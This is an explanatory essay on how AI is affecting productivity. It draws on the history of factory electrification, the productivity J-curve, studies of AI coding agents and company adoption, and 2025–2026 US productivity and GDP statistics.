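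The switch to electric motors took more than four decades. By 1929, they made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to the fact that existing factories still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Manufacturers also had to wait for cheap power from large utilities, whose real prices fell substantially only between about 1914 and 1917.

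When the productivity gains came, they were large. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to inputs of both labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, with gains in almost every major industry. But electricity was only one cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers had become more selective in hiring. Moving assembly lines also spread in those years. Industries that electrified more got more output from their capital, which suggests that electricity contributed to the surge but doesn't show by how much.

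The length of the delay also depends on when the count begins. The surge began about 36 years after motors first entered factories, but only two to five years after power became cheap. Analysts will expect a long wait if they compare AI with the first motors, but may expect large gains soon if they compare it with cheap power. Electrification is therefore good evidence that reorganisation matters, but a poor basis for predicting how long the delay will last.

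### Where the productivity J-curve comes from

Factory owners who rebuilt their plants could count the new buildings as investment. A company that rebuilds its procedures around AI has less to show for it in its accounts. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this makes productivity growth look too low at first and too high later. A simplified version of their argument begins with growth accounting, the standard method of measuring productivity growth:

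ΔA = ΔY − wΔL − rΔK

Δ means the change from one year to the next, and Y, L and K again stand for output, hours worked and physical capital. An extra hour of work produces w units of output, and an extra unit of capital produces r. ΔA is the change in output that hours and capital do not explain, which economists record as a change in productivity.

This calculation leaves out intangible investment, such as new procedures, cleaner data and staff training. Let Z be the value of the intangible assets that a company produces in a year, and U its stock of such assets from earlier years. Each unit of U adds q to yearly output. Z belongs with output because staff produced something of value, and U belongs with the inputs because it helps to produce this year's output. The corrected equation is

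ΔA = (ΔY + ΔZ) − wΔL − rΔK − qΔU

Subtracting the corrected equation from the standard one gives the error in measured productivity growth:

Error = qΔU − ΔZ

When a company starts a large rebuilding project, Z jumps while U has hardly grown. The error is negative, so productivity growth looks worse than it is. When the project ends, Z falls and the company still benefits from U, so productivity growth looks better than it is.

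Suppose an office with fixed staff and equipment produces 100 units of output a year. It spends a tenth of its working time on rebuilding in years 1 and 2, which creates 10 units of intangible assets each year. Each unit of these assets adds 0.25 units of output in every later year.

| Year | Measured output (Y) | Intangible investment (Z) | Intangible assets (U) | Change in measured output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
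| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | 92.5 | 10 | 10 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 105 | 0 | 20 | +12.5 |

Since hours and equipment don't change, standard accounting records every change in output as a change in productivity. It shows a fall of 10 units, a small recovery, and then a jump of 12.5. But corrected productivity never changes. In year 3, for example, the office produces 105 units, of which 5 are the return on its 20 units of intangible assets, leaving 100, the same as in year 0.

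Measured output starts to recover in year 2, although the office spends as much time on rebuilding as it did in year 1, because intangible investment lowers measured growth only while that investment is increasing. But the office loses 17.5 units of output in the first two years and then gains 5 a year, so it breaks even only in the middle of year 6, even though it earns 25% a year on its investment.

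For computers and software, the missing investment was large. In their 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that correcting for it, and for research and development, raises the level of American productivity by 11.3% at the end of 2004 and by 15.9% at the end of 2017. The official figures therefore understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points between those dates. The effects for software were continuing decades after companies began using it. For AI, the economists found small but growing effects several years before ChatGPT.

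A failed project also takes up working time, so its early figures look the same as a useful project's. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence of what the company is changing, or enough years of data to see whether output recovers.

### The evidence from American factories

McElheran and colleagues ran the best such test for AI so far. They linked two Census surveys of manufacturers, for 2017 and 2021, to records of sales, jobs and investment. The study covers AI used for purposes such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasts. About 23% of factories used some form of it in 2021.

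Factories that used more AI were slightly less productive. After the researchers accounted for size, industry, management practices and other technology, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use, a typical difference between factories, was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Another comparison, of about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017, found that performance fell by around 2% for the same increase in AI use.

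A further estimate put the loss much higher, at 44%. The researchers compared factories whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with factories whose managers did not. They assumed that this answer was related to productivity only through its effect on AI use. In support of that assumption, the answer did not predict productivity in two groups of factories where it did not predict AI use. But some managers who saw no lack of expertise may have been overconfident, and overconfidence can hurt a factory in other ways. The estimate also applies only to factories where expertise determined whether they used AI, about 3% of the sample, and the researchers do not present it as typical. The evidence for the size of the early loss is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a loss occurs.

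The later gains also appear in the data, with firms that used more AI in 2017 showing faster growth in sales, jobs and labour productivity by 2021. But this comparison includes only firms that survived, so it leaves out any that failed partly because of their AI projects. The data also don't include the year each firm adopted AI, so they can't show how long the dip lasted.

McElheran and colleagues explain the dip differently from the J-curve model, in which part of the loss exists only in the accounts. They found signs of real disruption in factories that adopted AI, which had more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older factories lost the most, and roughly half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked, such as making sure that ordinary workers knew the production targets and reviewed the results. Adopting AI damaged their old way of working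 before anything replaced it. Yu and colleagues found a similarly shaped dip in profit margins among large companies, but the evidence for it is weaker.

A chatbot is easier to try than a new production line, and a bad answer from one rarely halts production. Generative AI may therefore cause smaller early losses, at least while companies use it only for individual tasks. The factory results become more relevant once a company rebuilds a whole process around generative AI.

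### Why the delay could be shorter this time

AI needs much less new equipment than electricity did. Factory owners often waited until an old building wore out before putting up one suited to electric motors. An office can use AI on its existing computers and benefit from better models without replacing anything. Its old software and habits remain, and can be as hard to remove as the old shafts. But a company can change software one piece at a time, which was harder with a factory building.

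AI can also do some of the integration work itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. An AI system can write the code that connects two databases, describe an undocumented procedure or draft training material. The startup FazeShift automates the collection of money that customers owe. Every client has its own rules and exceptions. A traditional software company would need one group of people to program them and another to resolve the cases the software couldn't handle. FazeShift's AI agents do both jobs, according to Meyer's blog post *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*, which retells an academic case. In the experiment with 515 startups, one firm without technical staff built an AI system that sorts requests, checks them against the rules and sets prices. The firm's revenue rose from zero to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

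These examples show that AI can do integration work, but not how often it succeeds. Both companies are young and could choose processes that suited the technology. An AI agent in a 50-year-old insurance company would also have to deal with missing records, conflicting systems and departments that refuse access.

New companies can avoid the problem of old processes. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studied American startups that received their first venture funding between 2020 and 2024, along with companies from the startup programme Y Combinator. It compared firms built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees. Their share of engineers was 13% higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Investors valued the two groups about equally, so the AI-native firms were valued at about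 a third more per employee.

Valuations reflect investors' expectations rather than a company's output, and investors may have paid more for any firm that used AI in years when they were enthusiastic about it. The staffing figures are firmer evidence, and they suggest that firms built around AI organise work differently. Much of the difference comes from putting AI into the product, so that software does what a team of specialists would otherwise do for each customer, and less comes from giving existing employees AI tools.

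How fast AI-native firms could change the economy depends on how fast they grow. If they had 1% of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would pass half in the sixth year. Few firms grow that fast for that long, and some industries require licences, buildings or customer trust that takes years to earn. The change could come sooner if established companies buy services from the newcomers. A hospital that hires a company like FazeShift to collect its bills gets a rebuilt process without designing it.

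### What more capable AI could remove

Better AI would probably save the most time in finding uses and connecting systems. An AI system that can read a company's documents and monitor its software could suggest where to begin and write most of the code needed. But it can't use information that nobody has recorded, or open a database whose owner refuses access. Training would also take less time if workers could hand over a whole task in plain language, although someone would still have to learn how to supervise the work.

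Checking would take less work as errors become rarer. A second AI system can also review the work of the first, but this helps less if both make the same mistakes. Companies would still need time to learn how reliable a system is in their own work. If a serious error happens once in 10,000 invoices and an office handles 500 a week, the first one would take about 20 weeks on average to appear. A more capable model does not make invoices arrive faster, but the office could shorten the wait by testing the model on old invoices whose correct results it knows.

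However capable an AI system is, companies, insurers, courts and legislators still have to decide who pays for its mistakes. A good safety record can only make that decision easier. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a technology whose failures could do great damage should be adopted more slowly if it improves faster.

The same applies to roles and incentives. A better model makes reorganising more worthwhile, and competition from AI-native firms makes waiting riskier, so managers may push changes through sooner. But the supervisor in the invoice office must still agree to let software approve payments, or the company must overrule the supervisor.

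## Software development as the furthest-advanced case

If companies can rebuild work around AI quickly anywhere, it should be in software development, where most of the obstacles are smaller. The work is already digital, so an AI system can read nearly all of it. Many projects have automated tests that check whether the code still works, so programmers can find many mistakes within minutes. They also keep earlier versions, so they can undo a bad change. They can connect AI tools to their own systems without waiting for another department, because writing such connections is part of their job. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, give similar reasons for programmers' early lead: software work is digital, its results are easy to check, and it divides into many separate parts.

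### From suggestions to whole tasks

AI tools also reached programmers through the software they already used. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how the tools developed. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, the code-sharing site GitHub launched Copilot, which suggested the next piece of code as a programmer typed. Programmers then began asking chatbots for code and pasting in the answers. In September 2023, Copilot and a rival, Cursor, added chat to the editor. From early 2025, programmers could describe a task to an agent, an AI system that edits several files, runs the tests and corrects its own errors while the programmer watches. In May 2025, GitHub and OpenAI released agents that work unsupervised and return a finished proposal.

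AI was already writing a good deal of code before agents arrived. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions, the building blocks of a program, in the work of 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, a figure that Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates to the end of 2024.

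The quarterly survey by Bick and colleagues shows how use has grown since then in computer and mathematical occupations, which include jobs such as IT support as well as programming.

| | Q4 2024 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 53.0% | 71.9% | 77.6% |
| Hours assisted, all workers | 9.2% | 11.8% | 15.1% |
| Hours assisted, per user | 17.3% | 16.4% | 19.5% |
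| Time saved | 2.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% |

Assisted hours per user, calculated by dividing hours assisted by the share of users, rose by 13% for these workers over the whole period, compared with about 5% for the American workforce as a whole. But the entire increase came in the last quarter, and the samples for single occupations are small. An hour with AI saved these workers about 19 minutes, no more than it saved other people.

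Computing occupations also have a smaller lead than one might expect. According to Bick and colleagues, the share of hours assisted by AI in business and financial jobs rose from 4.7% to 8.4% over the same period. In scientific occupations, the share reached 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, briefly higher than in computing, then fell back to 10.1%.

The survey by Bick and colleagues may miss much of what agents do, because it measures how long people actively use AI. A programmer who spends five minutes describing a task, then attends a meeting while the agent works on it for two hours, could truthfully report five minutes. As agents do more unsupervised work, time spent using AI becomes a weaker measure of how much a job depends on it.

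### How people use Codex

OpenAI's records are more useful here. Codex, its agent for programming and other computer work, had more than 5 million weekly users in early June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Johnston and colleagues, all OpenAI employees or contractors, found that the number had grown more than fivefold since January. They compared users on personal plans, users on company plans and OpenAI's own staff.

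| June 2026 | Personal plans | Company plans | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output across Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran several agents at once that week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used a saved workflow that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Output is measured in tokens, and an agent can generate many of them for a single request, so the second row exaggerates how much work has moved to Codex. A few heavy users also account for most of Codex's output. Among engineers on company plans, Codex produced 88.3% of all output but only 26.8% of the average engineer's output.

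Still, companies' use of AI changed quickly. Chatterji and colleagues found that up to March 2026, ChatGPT and similar tools, rather than agents, produced the overwhelming majority of output at ChatGPT Enterprise customers. By June, Codex produced most of the output on company plans, although those plans also include one for smaller businesses.

People also began to request larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of Codex users on personal plans made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI classifier estimated these times from a small sample of users. The figures count requests whether or not Codex completed them successfully.

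Running several agents and saving workflows for reuse are closer to deep integration than asking a chatbot for code. Nearly everyone at OpenAI now works this way, but its staff know the models unusually well and can use them without limits. Most of its customers don't use Codex, and most of those who do run one agent at a time.

### A company that ordered a doubling

An ordinary software company is a fairer test. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

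The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

AI probably caused only part of the increase. To estimate how much, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. The comparison group included 113 developers with no logged use of the company's main AI tools. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further as use increased. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

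The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The main method gives an average gain of 22% over the whole period after adoption. Two stricter methods give gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods tend to understate a gain that grows over time. The logs also missed some AI use, since about a third of the 113 supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

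Engineers do not seem to have responded to the order for more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, so the company did not have to undo more of its work. But a defect can go unnoticed for months, and the researchers had no data on outages or on what customers gained from the changes.

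The company did rebuild part of how it works. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so it handed much of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. This is close to deep integration, because switching off its AI for a day would take away the tools that write most of its code and check much of it. The company reached this point within a year of the order, and its spending on one of the main tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. People remained a bottleneck, though. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others of the same size to get from the first human review to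 a decision.

Other organisations show a similar decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. It found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without visible AI involvement, and that the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, but among the most heavily automated contributors the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

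### Where the gain shrinks

The study by He and colleagues stops at the pull request, while Demirer and colleagues follow software to its release and use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records of their work and Microsoft's internal data on Copilot. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Current developers would have made a poor comparison group because many use AI without leaving a public trace.

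The table shows how much output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a release is a packaged version that other people can use.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unsupervised agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
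| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues get the totals by adding separate estimates, so nobody has observed a 180% rise in commits in a single group of developers. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the others come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so occasional programmers count as much as busy ones. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

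People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, the economists ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI programming tool, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if timing explained all of that increase, most of the 109% rise with supervised agents would remain. The result for releases is less certain because it covers only developers who had released something shortly before adopting AI. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, but hardly at all among users of the two other tools with separate results.

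The economists explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with people's effort:

G₂ = (θ × G₁^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

In the formula, G₁ is the factor by which output grows at one stage, and G₂ is the factor at the next. θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and ρ describes how easily that output can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data is θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3, so extra code is a poor substitute for reviewing, combining and planning. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula to that figure five times, from lines to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases, gives a factor of 1.09 for releases, close to the observed 1.10.

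With these values, even an unlimited amount of code would raise releases by less than 10%, a limit like the one in Amdahl's law. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also have helped with later stages. But Demirer and colleagues fitted two parameters to only five numbers. They also assumed that people put no more effort into the later stages, though developers who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing.

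The gain shrinks again once software reaches the public. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and new Android apps recovered modestly from a long decline. But total use of new apps did not rise. In the first three months after launch, each month's new Android apps together got about as many downloads in 2025 as in 2024, and new iPhone apps got about as many ratings. Downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, as they had before agents arrived. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

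Many of the additional apps may be poor, or good ones may go unnoticed because people have limited time and app stores can promote only so many. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. Their data also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell directly to other businesses. And because they count only new apps, the benefit would not appear if a bank used AI to improve its existing app. Flat downloads are therefore good evidence that the surge in new apps has had little effect so far, but weak evidence about the value of AI-written software in general.

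### What carries over to other occupations

Other office workers can take up agents quickly if their company removes the obstacles. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments, Codex's share of AI output rose from about 20% in early April 2026 to 75% within a month, while OpenAI ran training sessions and promoted its use. Outside OpenAI, the number of non-developers using Codex through company plans grew 189-fold between August 2025 and June 2026, though from a very small number, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. Codex still produced only 1.9% of AI output for the average legal worker on these plans.

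Fast checking is much harder to transfer to other kinds of work. A lawyer has no automated test that shows within minutes whether a contract will hold up in court, and a company cannot undo a wrong payment as easily as a bad change to code. Old systems are another problem, even for programmers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. An insurer's decades-old records are more like the older repositories.

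The loss between activity and final output probably carries over to other fields. A law firm whose staff draft twice as many contracts still needs partners to read them and clients who want them. Fields that cannot automate checking may lose even more of the gain.

Someone who expects deep integration within about two years has a good case. Agents became widely available only in early 2025, and by April 2026 an established company was using AI to write most of its code and review much of it. Each new kind of tool has also helped with later stages of the work. The 20% rise in releases with supervised agents was measured among people who adopted them in 2025, so it may understate the gains from newer models.

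A sceptic who expects a lot of activity but modest final output can reply that this company was an unusually favourable case, and that nobody has shown its customers got twice as much from it. Four years after Copilot's launch, workers in an occupation that suits AI better than almost any other used it in 15% of their hours. The evidence supports the optimist's view that a willing company can change quickly, but it also supports the sceptic's view that the change has produced only modest results so far.

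How soon other companies could catch up depends partly on why the gains grow over time. If the main reason is that developers need practice, every new company will have to wait months for the full benefit, but if it is better models, latecomers could get most of it at once. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use but could not separate practice from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The first Copilot users, whose model barely changed, showed no such rise. This points to better models as the main cause, although the two groups also used very different tools.

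## What shows in economic statistics

If AI is making American companies more productive, output per hour should eventually grow faster across the economy. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). During the quarter, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%.

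Productivity, or output per hour, grew by an average of 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019. Since then it has grown by 2.2% a year, the same as its average since 1947. It is now roughly 5% higher than it would be if the slower pace had continued. Workers' reported time savings would imply a gain of about 1.8% by mid-2026, more than a third of that difference.

The timing of the extra productivity growth only loosely fits AI as the cause. Most of it came after 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, but productivity had fallen in 2022, so part of the later growth was probably a recovery. Productivity then grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, while workers' reported time savings rose fairly steadily, by about 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points a year. Even if all those savings turned into output, they can't explain why growth was so much faster in 2024 than in 2025.

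### Why one quarter says little

An annual rate of 3.6% means that output per hour rose by about 0.9% in three months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics converts this into the growth that would result if the same pace continued for a year. The conversion also magnifies errors, so if the estimate of output is off by 0.2% in one quarter, the annual rate is off by about 0.8 percentage points.

| Quarter | Productivity growth, annual rate | Growth from a year earlier |
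|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Q1 2025 | −0.1% | 2.3% |
| Q2 2025 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Q1 2026 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Growth was above 4% for two quarters in the middle of 2025, then fell to 1.2%. Someone who looked only at the two strong quarters might have concluded that the AI boom had arrived. Year-over-year growth is much steadier and has drifted down since early 2026.

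The figures also change after publication. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. It will publish a new figure for the third quarter on December 8, and this will probably be higher too. The current third-quarter figure of 3.6% relied on an early estimate that GDP, the value of everything a country produces, grew by 3.4%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has since raised that estimate to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If estimated output growth in the business sector is raised by about as much and the estimate of hours worked stays the same, productivity growth will be roughly 4.5%.

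Revisions can also change conclusions about AI. In the St. Louis Fed's comparison, described earlier, AI could explain at most a little over a quarter of productivity growth in 2023 and 2024. The official growth figures for those years have since risen to 2.0% and 3.2%, which lowers AI's possible share to about a fifth without any new evidence about AI.

Productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to technology. Over the year to the third quarter, output grew by 2.3% and hours worked by only 0.2%. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics links the slow growth in hours to weak hiring and a labour force that is barely growing. Companies that can't or won't hire may get more from the staff they have, at least for a while. But some companies may be hiring less because AI lets them manage with fewer people,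 and the national figures can't separate the two explanations.

### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone's work more productive. GDP is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. A company that builds a data centre adds to investment straight away, even if the computers later stand idle, while a company that uses AI to process invoices adds to output only when it sells more or better services.

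Spending on building AI was very high in the third quarter of 2026. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives a first estimate of 12.7% annual growth in business investment. Investment grew by 37.4% in information processing equipment, 9.6% in software and 7.5% in research and development. The growth in business investment was later revised up to 16.1%, according to a Chinese financial news report, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision of GDP to the construction of AI infrastructure, software investment and consumer spending.

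Business investment makes up roughly a seventh of American GDP, so its growth of 16.1% contributes a little over two percentage points to GDP growth, equal to about half of the 4.3%. But much of the equipment comes from abroad. If a company imports a server for $100,000, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, and GDP does not change. As 牛 reports, rising imports subtracted about 2.6 points from growth in the quarter, and many of the chips and servers for data centres come from Asia and Mexico. Only some of those imports and some of the investment were for AI, but AI construction must still have added much less to growth, net of imports, than one would estimate from investment alone.

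Data centre construction may also have displaced home building, as Rainey (2026) suggests in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3%. Wiseman blames the fall on high mortgage rates. Both explanations could be right, since builders of homes and data centres compete for some of the same workers and loans.

Consumer spending was also strong, so AI construction was not the only source of growth. Growth this rapid also does not usually last from one quarter to the next. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites a late November estimate that put fourth-quarter growth at 2.9%.

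Construction can raise labour productivity as well as GDP, which makes the productivity figures harder to interpret. Suppose an economy's workers produce $80 an hour on average. If 5% of their hours move to building AI equipment, where an hour produces $150, average output rises to $83.50 an hour, a gain of 4.4%, even though nobody has used AI. The gain would disappear if the building stopped and those workers returned to their old jobs.

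To identify the effects of AI use, researchers need to link it to results for particular companies, workers or industries.

### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions about AI to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to their firm's labour productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years. More than 90% said it had made no difference to employment.

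The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, with output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%. About half of the productivity gain would therefore come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. American workers who answered the same questions, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

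A gain of 1.4% over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year. American executives expected 2.25%, or about three-quarters of a point a year. That would be large by the standards of national productivity growth, about equal to the difference between the averages before and after 2019. But most of the executives making these forecasts report no gain so far. They may know about projects that have yet to produce gains, or they may share the general enthusiasm about AI. Most of them have limited experience of it themselves, with average use of 1.5 hours a week.

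*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results from the United States at almost the same time. It draws on a survey of nearly 750 executives, most of them chief financial officers. The main group of 603 belonged to the panel of a quarterly survey by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. On average, these executives said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026.

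The researchers then checked these answers by asking the same people how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and number of employees, and calculating the change in revenue per employee. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and its staff by 0.2%, for example, revenue per employee rose by about 0.8%. By this measure, the gains in 2025 were about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. Even the larger of these gains was less than half the average gain that executives perceived.

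Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delays before improvements bring in revenue, along with better quality that customers have not yet paid for. That is plausible, since a finance department that closes its books two days earlier doesn't sell anything more that month. Executives could also be overestimating what AI has done. If the problem is delay, revenue should catch up over the next year or two, which wouldn't necessarily happen if executives are overestimating. The executives expect it to catch up, and forecast gains of more than 2% in revenue per employee for finance and skilled services in 2026.

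Members of the panel have predicted their firms' sales growth quite accurately, which gives some support to their estimates of AI's effect on sales. But working out how much of a firm's sales is due to AI is harder than predicting total sales, because nobody can check the answer against the accounts.

Even accurate revenue figures might overstate the benefit to the economy. The firms with the largest gains tended to invest in AI to develop better products or reach more customers, rather than to cut costs. If one insurer uses AI to win customers from another, its revenue per employee rises while its rival's falls, and the industry may produce no more than before. Revenue also rises when a firm charges higher prices.

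The two surveys disagree less than their headline results suggest, because one reports how many executives saw any effect and the other reports its average size. If 11% of firms gained 5% each and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.55%, within the range that Baslandze and colleagues calculated from revenue. The questions also differed. Executives judged the effect on sales per employee in one survey and on labour productivity more generally in the other, where they could count savings that had not reached the sales figures. Baslandze and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent. Together, the surveys suggest that AI had raised productivity at the average firm by the end of 2025, but probably by less than 1%.

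### Pay records and industries

Denmark keeps detailed records of everyone's jobs and pay, so Danish researchers could avoid relying entirely on people's impressions. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations that seemed well suited to chatbots, such as software development, accounting and journalism. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

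A study of 11 occupations found no significant effect of AI on earnings or recorded hours in any of them, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Yet users in the study reported saving about 3% of their working time. American users in mid-2026 reported saving 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, or a little over 5%.

The Danish result is strong evidence that chatbots had not changed pay or hours much by 2024, but weaker evidence about productivity. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of the time savings had turned into higher earnings. Even at 7%, a 3% time saving would raise pay by about 0.2%, too little for the study to detect. Workers may have produced more while their employers kept the benefit, or they may have used the time for something else. Recorded hours may also stay the same when someone finishes a report early but remains at the office.

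In the United States, productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, but hourly compensation rose by only 1.0% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workers' share of business output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nobody has shown that AI caused the decline, but because pay can lag behind productivity, a study of wages could miss a real productivity gain.

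In a November 2025 St. Louis Fed article, Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who ran the American survey of assisted hours, compared each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT's release with its growth before the pandemic. Productivity growth tended to increase more in industries whose workers reported saving more time with AI, as one would expect if the reported savings were real and turned into output.

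However, the comparison covers only a few broad industries, and the economists do not treat it as proof that AI caused the difference. Workers at technology companies, for example, use AI a great deal, but these companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut staff, which alone could have raised their output per hour after 2022.

The expected effect is also small compared with the usual differences between industries. If workers in one industry save an extra 1% of their hours and use all of that time for more work, the industry's output per hour should rise once, by about 1%. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 1.9% in factories that make durable goods such as cars and machines, and fell by 0.7% in those that make goods such as food and paper. That gap of 2.6 percentage points could easily hide a one-point AI effect or be mistaken for one.

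The Danish records and the industry comparison are therefore compatible. The Danish records cover individual workers' pay up to 2024, while the industry comparison covers industries' output and includes more recent months. Both are consistent with a modest gain but don't fit a large one very well, because a gain of 10% in the most exposed occupations would probably have shown up in pay, hours or output by now.

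### What the statistics leave out

Much of what people do with AI is free, and GDP counts services at the price people pay. If someone asks ChatGPT to explain a rental contract instead of paying a lawyer $200, GDP may fall by $200, although that person gets the same help and keeps the money.

Economists can estimate the value of a free service by finding out how much people would have to be paid to give it up. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, offered Americans a choice between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a sum of money. By varying the sum, they estimated that the average user valued a month of access at $98. With about 82 million adult users, this comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024.

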